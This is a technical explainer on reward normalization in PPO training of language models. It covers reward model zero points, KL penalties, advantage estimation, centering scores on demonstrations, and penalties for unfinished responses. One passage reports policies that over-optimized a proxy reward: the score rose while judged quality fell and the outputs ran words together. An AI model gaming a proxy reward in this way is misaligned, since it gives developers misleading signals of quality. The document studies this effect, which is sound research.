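# Reward normalization in PPO training of language models

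## How a reward score reaches the policy update

Reward normalization means shifting, rescaling or capping the scores given to a language model's responses during reinforcement learning. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human judgments about which responses are better and train a reward model to predict those judgments. Finally, an optimization algorithm changes the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

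Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a classic algorithm for the last step. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) used it to train a language model against a learned reward model, and OpenAI then used it for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Atari games supply their own points, but a reward model's scores have no natural zero, and their spread differs from one reward model to the next. How this affects training depends on the calculations that turn a score into an update.

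### The models involved

The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one, and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the response.

The reward model takes a prompt and a complete response and returns one number, the reward model score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts tokens with a layer that outputs a single value. The reward model stays fixed while PPO runs.

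The critic, or value model, has the same structure as the reward model, but PPO uses its output at every token as a prediction of the total reward still to come. InstructGPT's developers started the critic from the reward model's weights and used a single reward model of 6 billion parameters for policies of every size up to 175 billion. In preliminary experiments for *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing such methods with simulated feedback, starting the critic from the reward model gave much higher scores than starting it from the fine-tuned language model.

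PPO also needs a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before PPO training. In *Lecture 4*, Lambert estimates that if each of the four models has 7 billion parameters, their weights take up about 14 gigabytes each, or 56 gigabytes in total, not counting working memory.

### Why the scores have no natural zero

People find it hard to grade a response with a consistent number, so labelers compare responses instead. The usual loss for one comparison is

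$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where r is the reward model score, "chosen" is the response that the labeler preferred, and σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the chosen response scores 5 and the rejected one 4. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. Scores of 105 and 104 give exactly the same loss, because only the difference enters the formula. Adding any constant to every score therefore changes nothing in the reward model's training, and the zero point is arbitrary. The constant could even differ from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt.

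The reward model's training loss partly constrains the spread of its scores. As *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) explains, the model learns to predict the log odds that a labeler will prefer one response to the other. A gap of 1 between two scores means a predicted 73% chance that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%, so doubling every score would change the loss. How large the gaps become still depends on the data and the model.

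Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) report measurements that show both points in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They used Pythia, an open family of language models, to reproduce OpenAI's work on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained reward models of three sizes, with four random seeds for each size. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation across seeds.

| Size of reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation of scores |
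|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.11 ± 0.94 | 1.66 ± 0.09 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.93 ± 2.39 | 1.36 ± 0.21 |
| 6.9 billion | 4.78 ± 1.55 | 1.91 ± 0.08 |

Changing only the seed shifted the mean score by a point or two but barely changed the spread, as expected from a loss that fixes the differences between scores but not their zero point. These models shared a dataset and a training recipe. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, reports that output ranges can differ much more across training settings, although its PPO runs performed well despite the variation.

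The calculations below use a batch of four responses with raw scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is about 1.58 (dividing the summed squared deviations by four rather than three). Reference demonstrations, the human-written responses in the fine-tuning dataset, score 2 on average under the same reward model. The response that scores 1 is therefore worse than a typical human answer, although its score looks mildly good by itself. The weight of the penalty in the next step, β, is 0.05, as in the runs of Huang and colleagues.

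### From one score to a reward for every token

The reward model judges only complete responses, so its score arrives at the last token. At every token, the last one included, PPO implementations also charge a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For token t the penalty is

$$\beta\,\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big].$$

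Here a_t is the token, s_t is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The penalty lowers the reward for a token that is more probable under the policy than under the reference model, and slightly raises it for a token that is less probable. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

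Each token's reward is the negative of its KL penalty, and the reward score is added at the last token. Huang and colleagues give a real example in which the reward is 4.5 at the final token and consists only of small KL terms at the earlier ones.

Some implementations replace the reward model's score with a fixed value when a response doesn't end properly. Ziegler and colleagues assigned −1 to summaries without a line break in the right place, and Huang and colleagues do the same for responses that lack the end token. This value is a penalty only if ordinary scores are above −1, which is one practical reason the zero point of the reward scale matters.

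### What the total reward aims at

Add up the token-level rewards of a whole response and the result is the score minus β times the log of how much more probable the response has become. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this is the KL-regularized objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

with x for the prompt and y for the response. One can write down the policy that maximizes it:

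$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The optimal policy π\* gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by e raised to the score divided by β, and divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the short proof line by line. Moving the score inside the logarithm turns the objective into β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The policy does not affect the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the policy equals π\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior and the exponentiated score is the evidence.

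In the formula, a constant added to every score cancels against Z, and multiplying every score by a factor has the same effect as dividing β by that factor.

At ordinary values of β, the optimal policy strongly favors responses with higher scores. Suppose the reference model finds two responses to the same prompt equally likely, and they score 5 and 4. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely to produce the higher-scoring one. PPO runs generally stop well before reaching this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues compared their runs with an estimate of the optimum on a task where the true reward was known. A significant gap remained after 2 million sampled continuations, though more training largely closed it.

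Getting closer to the optimum is not always desirable, because the reward model is only a proxy for human judgment. In two of the 1-billion-parameter runs of Huang and colleagues, the policy drifted to KL divergences of around 50 and 85. At β = 0.05, a divergence of 50 subtracts 2.5 points from the objective, but the score rose by more than the penalty, so these runs did well by that measure. Yet GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the policy had learned to run words together without spaces. β sets how many points of score offset each unit of KL divergence from the reference model, so its value means little without knowing the scale of the scores. *AlpacaFarm* makes the same observation in passing, and uses a β of 0.02 with human feedback and 0.002 with simulated feedback.

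### From token-level rewards to advantages

PPO weights each token's update by its advantage, which is how much better the token turned out than the critic predicted. If PPO used the raw reward instead, and every response in a batch scored between 101 and 105, the update would make all of them more likely, including the poor ones.

The standard estimator comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, usually shortened to GAE. It starts from the surprise at each token,

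$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where r_t is the token-level reward, V is the critic's prediction, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Language model training commonly sets γ to 1, meaning no discount. If the critic expected 3.0 before a token and expects 3.2 after it, the token brought good news worth 0.2, less any KL penalty. The advantage adds up the surprises from this token onward, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

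$$A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With λ = 0, the advantage is just the critic's one-step prediction error. This estimate has little noise, but it is biased whenever the critic is wrong. With λ = 1, the advantage is the actual sum of later rewards minus the critic's prediction. This removes the bias caused by the critic's errors, but the estimate then includes all the noise in those rewards. Huang and colleagues use λ = 0.95.

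In this example, the response with a score of 5 has four tokens, the last of which is the end token. The log ratios (log π minus log π_ref) and the critic's predictions in the table are invented. The other values follow from the formulas, with β = 0.05, γ = 1 and λ = 0.95.

| Token | Log ratio | Token-level reward | Critic's prediction | Surprise δ | Advantage | Critic's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
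| 1 | 0.2 | −0.010 | 3.0 | 0.190 | 1.789 | 4.789 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.005 | 3.2 | 0.405 | 1.683 | 4.883 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.020 | 3.6 | 0.780 | 1.345 | 4.945 |
| 4 (end) | 0.1 | 4.995 | 4.4 | 0.595 | 0.595 | 4.995 |

Code computes the advantage column from the bottom up, since each advantage is the token's surprise plus 0.95 times the advantage in the row below. All four advantages are positive because the response did better than the critic predicted, so PPO will make each token in the response more likely.

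In a response this short, the score reaches the first token almost undiminished. Huang and colleagues' summaries run up to 53 tokens, and at that length the prediction error at the end token reaches the first token with a weight of 0.95⁵², about 0.07. The score then affects the updates for early tokens almost entirely through the critic's predictions. The critic must therefore predict in the same units as the rewards, and any adjustment that changes those units during training leaves it predicting in the old ones.

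The critic's value estimates may also start out inaccurate. A reward model is trained only on its output at the end token, and Huang and colleagues found that its outputs at all other tokens were almost always negative. A critic copied from the reward model starts with those outputs as its value estimates.

### The two losses

PPO generates a batch of responses, freezes their advantages, and then takes several gradient steps on the same data. For each token it tracks the ratio ρ of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability when the policy wrote it. The policy loss multiplies each advantage by this ratio, clipped on the side where the update would gain from moving it further:

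$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[c_t A_t\big], \qquad c_t = \begin{cases} \min(\rho_t,\, 1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t \ge 0, \\ \max(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t < 0, \end{cases}$$

typically with ε = 0.2. The first token in the table has an advantage of 1.789, so raising its probability lowers the loss, but only until the token is 1.2 times as likely as before. Past that point there is nothing more to gain. For a token with a negative advantage the gain stops at 0.8. The limit works on one side only: when the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the loss counts the whole of the damage. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the original PPO paper by Schulman and colleagues reports an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all.

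The clip limits the probability ratio but not the size of the advantage. On the first gradient step every ratio is 1, so no clipping occurs and the gradient for a token is its advantage times the gradient of its log probability, which means that doubling the advantage doubles the gradient. Lambert points out that with a single pass over an undivided batch, the ratio stays at 1 and the clip has no effect. In practice, developers make several passes or split the batch into minibatches, so later steps start from a policy that has already changed. Huang and colleagues make four passes over an undivided batch of 512 responses, while InstructGPT's developers made one pass over eight minibatches of 64.

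The critic learns from a squared error:

$$L_{\text{value}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(s_t) - \hat G_t\big)^2, \qquad \hat G_t = A_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t).$$

The critic's target is the advantage plus the critic's earlier prediction, as in the last column of the table. (Some descriptions, including *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), use the plain sum of later rewards, which would be 4.97 for the first token instead of 4.789.) Many implementations clip here too, so that moving a prediction more than a set distance from its old value in one round of updates doesn't reduce the loss any further. Huang and colleagues set this distance to 0.2, the same figure as for the policy, but the critic's 0.2 is in points of reward, while the policy's is a ratio without units. A change of 0.2 points is small when scores run from 1 to 5 and large when a reward model's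 scores all lie within half a point of each other.

A coefficient then weighs the critic's loss against the policy's. Huang and colleagues use 0.1, while Lambert gives 0.5 to 1.0 as the typical range. Because the critic's loss squares its errors and the policy's does not, the best coefficient presumably depends on the scale of the rewards.

### Four places to normalize

The first chance to normalize rewards comes before PPO begins, once the reward model is trained. Developers run the reward model over a fixed set of responses, compute one or two constants from the scores, and build them into its last layer. InstructGPT set the average score of reference demonstrations to zero, while Ziegler et al. set both the mean and the variance, using responses sampled from the starting model. These constants stay fixed during PPO, so the same response gets the same score throughout training.

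Each batch's scores are adjusted during training, after the reward model has run and before the KL penalty is applied. The constants come from the current batch or from running statistics over all batches so far, and they change as the policy improves. A score of 4 is above average in the example batch but could be below average a thousand steps later. Because β is fixed, rescaling the scores at this point also changes their weight relative to the KL penalty, possibly with every batch.

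An implementation can instead rescale the token-level rewards after combining the score with the KL penalty. Dividing these rewards by their standard deviation scales the score and the penalty by the same factor, so their relative weight stays the same. However, this standard deviation is computed over every token in the minibatch rather than over the scores alone. Nearly all of those tokens have a reward close to zero, so the standard deviation depends on the length of the responses as well as on how their scores vary.

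Advantages are normalized last. Lambert's code computes the critic's targets before it standardizes the advantages, so the critic still predicts in the units of the token-level rewards, and only the policy loss uses the rescaled values. By then GAE has combined the score, KL penalty and critic error into one number per token, so rescaling cannot change their proportions.

An implementation can combine several normalization steps. Huang and colleagues set the zero point of the reward model, optionally whiten the token-level rewards, and whiten the advantages, so a single score can be adjusted three times before the policy update.

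## Setting the average score of reference demonstrations to zero

One remedy for a reward model's arbitrary zero point is to set the average score of human-written text to zero. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* shifted the reward model's outputs after training so that "the reference summaries from our dataset achieve a mean score of 0". The InstructGPT team noted that a shift doesn't change the reward model's loss, and likewise added a bias "so that the labeler demonstrations achieve a mean score of 0".

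The procedure takes one pass over the fine-tuning dataset. Developers feed the trained reward model each prompt with its human-written response, average the N scores, and subtract the average m from the constant term of the last layer:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b, \qquad m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r\big(x_i, y_i^{\text{demo}}\big), \qquad b_{\text{new}} = b - m.$$

Here h is the list of numbers the network computes at the end of the response, w is the layer's weights and b is its bias. Huang and colleagues ran this calculation over their dataset of Reddit posts with human summaries, which has 116,722 training examples. The calculation takes much less compute than a PPO run that generates and scores a million responses.

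Because the comparison loss ignores constant shifts, it never trains this bias, and changing the bias undoes nothing that the reward model has learned.

In the example batch, the demonstrations average 2, so the scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5 become −1, 0, 2 and 3. The standard deviation is still 1.58. The worst response now has a negative score because it scored below the average human demonstration.

### Why the shift should cancel

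The shift does not change the optimal policy, because Z cancels it in the policy's formula. Each prompt has its own Z, so this holds even when the shift differs from prompt to prompt.

The same holds for the average direction of a policy update. A policy gradient weights the gradient of each response's log probability by its reward, so subtracting m adds −m times the average of those gradients. That average is zero:

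$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so the policy cannot make every response more likely at once. But in a finite batch, the sampled gradients don't cancel exactly, and a large constant in the rewards amplifies the leftover noise.

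An accurate baseline also removes that noise. Subtracting the batch mean of 3 from the raw scores gives −2, −1, 1 and 2. The centered scores have a mean of 1, and subtracting it gives the same four numbers. PPO's critic provides a baseline at each token. With no discounting, an accurate critic's predictions all fall by m when the scores do. At every token but the last, the surprise δ contains the difference between two predictions, so m cancels. At the last token, the reward and the prediction both fall by m, so δ is unchanged there too, and every advantage stays the same.

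This argument needs the shift to reach every reward and every prediction. Common implementation choices can break either condition.

### Fixed scores for unfinished responses

Replacing the score of an unfinished response with −1 breaks the first condition, because −1 stays fixed when all the other scores shift. It is 2 points below the worst response in the raw example batch, but ties with the worst response after centering. If the reward model gave the demonstrations an average score of −6, the same four responses would score −7, −6, −4 and −3 before centering. An unfinished response would then get the highest reward in the batch, and PPO would train the policy not to stop.

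Huang and colleagues' reproduction of Ziegler and colleagues' code describes a rule from the experiments on writing style: a continuation received −1 if it had no period between tokens 16 and 24. The reward scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on samples from the starting model, so −1 meant one standard deviation below the average sample. If the scores are centered on demonstrations instead, −1 means one point below the average human answer. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's summarization team used the same −1 rule, since the summaries from its released model always ended properly and within the length limit.

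Their measurements of reward models show how much the position of −1 could vary if the scores were not centered. The scores come from the validation set of human comparisons, and each ± is again a standard deviation across four seeds.

| Size of reward model | Mean score | Lowest score | Highest score | Distance of −1 below the mean, in standard deviations of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.11 ± 0.94 | −5.46 ± 1.75 | 8.27 ± 0.99 | 1.9 |
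| 2.8 billion | 0.93 ± 2.39 | −5.04 ± 2.55 | 5.96 ± 2.45 | 1.4 |
| 6.9 billion | 4.78 ± 1.55 | −3.02 ± 1.42 | 11.75 ± 2.20 | 3.0 |

The last column uses the average mean and the average spread (1.66, 1.36 and 1.91 points), so it doesn't show the variation between seeds. If a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model's mean score were one seed-to-seed standard deviation below average, it would be about −1.46, and the −1 given to an unfinished summary would be better than the average finished summary's score. If the mean were one standard deviation above average, −1 would be more than three standard deviations below it.

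Huang and colleagues present these figures without saying whether they computed them before or after centering. Before seems more likely. If the reference summaries averaged zero, a mean of 4.78 would imply that the typical summary in the validation set had about a 99% predicted chance of beating an average reference, which is hard to believe because the set includes samples from many different models. Centering every seed on the same reference summaries should also have removed much of the variation in the mean across seeds.

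Centering doesn't make a score of −1 for unfinished responses safe on every prompt. Huang and colleagues print several summaries of one Reddit post with scores from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, including −1.66 for the human summary and −3.42 for the fine-tuned model's. If PPO used these scores, an unfinished response would score higher than both. If the critic predicted about −3.4 for this post, a score of −1 would produce a positive advantage, and PPO would reinforce the failure to stop. The same problem arises on any prompt where the policy usually scores below −1.

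TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, has changed how it handles the scores of unfinished responses. In June 2024, its *PPOv2 Trainer* guide described an option that replaced the score of an unfinished response with a fixed value. The later guide, *PPO Trainer*, recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from the score instead. With a penalty of 1, an unfinished response's score might fall from 4 to 3 on the raw scale, or from 2 to 1 on the centered scale. The response loses one point relative to the rest of the batch on both scales, so the choice of zero point no longer affects the size of the penalty. According to the *TRL documentation* for July 2026, the penalty must be positive and is off unless the user sets it.

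Subtraction, however, keeps a score that the reward model was not trained to produce, since training covers only the output at the end token. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model outputs 0.65 at the end token of a summary that closes with "leave me alone?", but 0.24 at the question mark, −1.83 at "alone" and −3.93 at "me". If an implementation reads the score at the last available token and subtracts a penalty of 1, a summary cut off after "me" gets −4.93, while one that lacks only the end token gets −0.76. Replacement would give −1 to both. The effect of subtracting one point also depends on the scale of the scores. One point is about half a standard deviation for the 6.9-billion-parameter reward models in the table and nearly three quarters of one for the 2.8-billion-parameter models.

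Hugging Face's published results don't show which rule works better. With replacement, a judge preferred the PPO model's summaries 52.8% of the time, compared with 34.4% for the fine-tuned model. With a subtracted penalty of 1, the figures were 64.7% and 33.0%. But GPT-3.5 judged the earlier evaluation and GPT-4o mini judged the later one, so the difference could come from the judge or from other changes to the code.

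### A critic with a different zero point

The shift also fails to cancel when developers apply it to the rewards but not to the critic. This happens, for example, if they copy the critic from the reward model before centering the scores. In the four-token example from the previous section, the final score would fall from 5 to 3, while the critic would still predict values between 3.0 and 4.4.

| Token | Advantage if the critic shifts with the scores | Advantage if the critic keeps the old zero point |
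|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.789 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 1.683 | −0.122 |
| 3 | 1.345 | −0.555 |
| 4 (end) | 0.595 | −1.405 |

Although this is the best response in the batch, PPO would now make three of its four tokens less likely, the end token most of all. The error is uneven because only the surprise at the last token contains the full 2 points, and GAE shrinks it with every step back toward the first token. Subtracting the batch's average advantage would remove part of the error but leave it uneven across tokens. A critic that predicts too high a score therefore discourages the last tokens, including the end token, while one that predicts too low a score encourages them.

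Putting m into the bias before copying the critic avoids this mismatch, provided the critic keeps the reward model's last layer. OpenAI's summarization team centered the reward model at the end of its training and started the critic from its parameters, so the two presumably matched. When they match, centering doesn't change the first advantages or correct the copied critic's low predictions before the end token, because it shifts the rewards and all the predictions by the same amount.

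Centering helps more when the critic starts from scratch. In Ziegler and colleagues' code, the weights and bias of the critic's last layer start at zero, so the critic initially predicts zero for every input. With the raw scores from the example, all four responses would score above that prediction, and PPO would begin by reinforcing all of them. With centered scores, the worst response scores below the prediction and the second-worst scores about equal to it. Zero is a sensible first prediction here because a policy just trained to imitate the demonstrations should score near their average.

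A critic can learn a constant offset, so the damage should be temporary, but value clipping slows the correction. At the limit of 0.2 points per batch that Huang and colleagues use, the critic would need about ten of the run's roughly 1,950 batches to correct a 2-point error. Those batches come at the start, though, when the policy is closest to the reference model and misdirected updates can do lasting harm.

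### Training curves and the lack of a direct test

A centered scale also makes the logs easier to read. When a batch's average score reaches zero, the reward model rates the policy's responses as highly, on average, as the demonstrations. On a raw scale, a score of zero could correspond to any level of quality. Hugging Face's guide to PPO shows two sample summaries with scores of 3.92 and 6.84, but a reader can't tell from these scores whether either summary is good without knowing how the same reward model scores human summaries. Raw scores from different reward models aren't comparable either, so a curve that levels off at 5 under one model doesn't indicate a better policy than a curve that levels off at 2 under another.

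A model can score above zero by producing outputs that the reward model rates higher, on average, than the reference demonstrations. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The reward curve in such a project would probably start a little below zero and end above it. Centering doesn't put different reward models on the same scale, so a one-point rise can be large for one and modest for another.

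The reproductions don't measure how much centering improves the trained model. Huang and colleagues applied it as a fixed part of their recipe, and their comparison of reward treatments switched only reward whitening on and off. An isolated test would train with and without the shift over several seeds, keeping the reward model, the critic and the rule for unfinished responses the same. By the argument above, centering should make little difference when the critic shares the reward model's zero point and any penalty for an unfinished response is subtracted from its score. It could make a large difference when −1 replaces that score.

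### Subtracting each prompt's own reference score

Some implementations subtract a different number for each prompt. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* gives an example for trlX, a training framework by the group CarperAI that was inspired by TRL. Its reward function scores the policy's summary of a Reddit post, scores the human summary of the same post, and returns the difference:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - r\big(x, y^{\text{demo}}_x\big).$$

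The correction has to happen in the reward function or somewhere else outside the reward model, since one bias cannot hold a separate constant for each post. (The reward model in this example has no bias in its last layer anyway.)

This formula differs from OpenAI's method, though Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx* sets it beside OpenAI's sentence about a mean score of zero as if the two were equivalent. If the four responses in the example batch answer four different posts, whose human summaries score 0, 1, 3 and 4, OpenAI's method subtracts the average of 2 and gives −1, 0, 2 and 3. Subtracting each post's own reference score gives 1, 1, 1 and 1, because all the variation in the raw scores came from the posts.

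The best argument for subtracting each post's own reference score is that a reward model's zero point can differ from post to post, and subtracting a single mean can't remove those differences. The resulting score also shows how likely a labeler is predicted to prefer a summary to the reference. In Huang and colleagues' Reddit example, the PPO model's summary scores 2.87 and the human one −1.66. The difference of 4.53 corresponds to a predicted 99% chance that a labeler would prefer the PPO summary. The fine-tuned model's summary scores −1.76 after the subtraction, which corresponds to a chance of about 15%.

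The drawback is that one human summary may be unusually good or bad, and its quality then affects the reward for every response to that post. If the reference scores in the example were 4, 3, 1 and 0 instead, their average would still be 2, but the differences would be −3, −1, 3 and 5, with twice the standard deviation of the raw scores. In general,

$$\mathrm{Var}(r - r_{\text{demo}}) = \mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Var}(r_{\text{demo}}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, r_{\text{demo}}).$$

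When policy and reference scores have equal variance, subtracting each prompt's reference score from the policy's score reduces the variance only if the two scores' correlation across prompts exceeds 0.5. Weights & Biases says it subtracts the reference score because raw scores have high variance, but it doesn't report the correlation or a run without the subtraction.

Variance that depends only on the prompt also does limited harm. The shift still cancels in the optimal policy, and the critic takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to predict higher scores for some posts. But its input doesn't include the human summary, so it has to estimate that summary's score from the post. If the summary for a new post is poor, all responses to that post can therefore score higher than the critic predicts.

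The method also needs a human-written response for every prompt used in PPO. Reddit posts with summaries meet this requirement, but InstructGPT's roughly 31,000 PPO prompts came from customers' requests and had no human-written answers. A single mean score, computed on the separate set of demonstrations, works for both datasets.

### Centering as part of the reward model's loss

Developers can also center the scores while training the reward model, with no reference responses at all. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a term that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward opposite values. Written as a loss to minimize, it is

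$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big) + \eta\,\big(r(\text{chosen}) + r(\text{rejected})\big)^2,$$

where η is a small positive number. Take η = 0.01. Scores of 5 and 4 add 0.81 to the comparison loss of 0.31, while scores of 105 and 104 add about 437. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 add nothing and keep the same difference. For a single pair the added term depends only on the sum and the comparison loss only on the difference, so the model can satisfy both.

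Eisenstein and colleagues added this term to the loss so that they could combine several reward models, for instance by taking the median of their scores, rather than to stabilize PPO. Combining scores requires a common zero point. Suppose model A gives two responses 5 and 4, while model B gives them 1 and 3. Taking the lower score for each response yields 1 and 3, so the second response wins. Adding 10 to all of model B's scores doesn't change its preference loss, but the lower scores become 5 and 4, so the first response wins. A reward model trained on ratings of single responses, such as labels for factual accuracy, doesn't need the term because the ratings already fix its zero point.

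TRL offers the same term as an option for training reward models, off by default. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* recommends a coefficient of 0.01. Because the term acts on each prompt's comparisons, it can reduce the differences between prompts that remain after subtracting a single mean, without making the result depend on one human answer.

The term also slightly reduces the spread of scores. If labelers compare three responses to a prompt with each other, and the model scores them 2, 0 and −2, the average is already zero. But the pairs sum to 2, 0 and −2, so at η = 0.01 the term still adds about 0.027 per comparison to the loss. It is zero only when all three scores are zero, so it pulls them closer together.

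Zero here is near the middle of the responses that labelers compared, which may be much worse or better than human demonstrations. If a weak model wrote those responses, a competent policy would start PPO well above zero, and a fixed −1 for an unfinished response would be a harsher penalty than on a scale centered on demonstrations.

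## Fixing the mean and variance of scores before training

Centering shifts the mean of the scores but doesn't change their spread. Ziegler and colleagues fixed both, normalizing their reward model to "mean 0 and variance 1" on the starting model's responses to keep the reward scale consistent across training.

The team especially needed consistent scores because, in some runs, labelers kept judging new samples during PPO. In a single run, the team retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from a new random last layer. Without normalization, the zero point and spread of the scores could have jumped at each retraining, with no matching adjustment to β or the critic.

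Huang and colleagues describe how the released code does this. It multiplies the reward model's raw output by a number called the gain and adds another called the bias:

$$r_{\text{norm}}(x,y) = g\,r(x,y) + b, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sigma}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu}{\sigma}.$$

To find the two numbers, the code takes four steps:

1. Set the gain to 1 and the bias to 0, which exposes the raw scores.
2. Draw prompts from the task's dataset and let the starting model answer them.
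3. Score these responses and compute their mean μ and standard deviation σ.
4. Set the gain and bias from the formula above.

The code runs this procedure both before and after it trains the reward model. Before training, the last layer has random weights, so the spread of its outputs is arbitrary. If that spread were large, the model would start with confident but random predictions about labelers' choices, which the first pass presumably prevents. Training changes the spread again, so the procedure must be repeated before PPO can use the scores.

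Suppose the starting model's responses have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The gain is then 0.5 and the bias −0.5, so the example batch's scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5 become 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. Because the gain and bias don't depend on the batch, its normalized scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.79, not 0 and 1. The best response scores two standard deviations above the starting model's mean. The normalized scores can no longer be read directly as log odds, because a gap of 1 now equals 2 raw points, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 88% instead of 73%.

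### Scale and β as a single setting

Rescaling the scores is equivalent to changing β, as the formula for the optimal policy implies. Putting the normalized score into the objective gives the exchange rate:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \mu - \sigma\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

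The normalized run therefore has the same optimum as a run on raw scores with a KL coefficient of σβ. With σ = 2, a β of 0.05 on normalized scores is equivalent to 0.1 on raw scores. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and have raw scores of 5 and 4, the optimal policy favors the better one by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Without normalization, the same β of 0.05 would give a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million.

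Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, conclude from this equivalence that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still lead to different policies. According to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), subtracting the mean fixes the zero point, and dividing by the standard deviation rescales the effective temperature, as β does here.

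When scores are normalized, the KL penalty coefficient β is measured in standard deviations of score per nat of KL divergence, whichever reward model is used. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is computed with natural logarithms. The table converts the coefficients of three projects to this unit. The third project, Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), standardized scores before subtracting the KL penalty.

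| Runs | β as reported | Standard deviation of scores | β per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, 2019 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Reddit summaries, 2024, 1 billion parameters | 0.05 | 1.66 | 0.030 |
| Reddit summaries, 2024, 2.8 billion | 0.05 | 1.36 | 0.037 |
| Reddit summaries, 2024, 6.9 billion | 0.05 | 1.91 | 0.026 |
| Llama 2-Chat, 7 and 13 billion | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
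| Llama 2-Chat, 34 and 70 billion | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |

The 2019 rows come from Ziegler and colleagues, and the 2024 rows from the later reproduction on Pythia models. Their coefficients for Reddit summaries, 0.03 and 0.05, are nearly the same after adjusting for the spread of the scores. The match is approximate because the 2024 spreads come from a validation set of comparisons, not from the starting model's samples. Meta's penalties were 3 to 20 times weaker than the 2019 penalties.

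Normalization makes β comparable only up to a point, because σ mixes two kinds of variation:

$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x]\big).$$

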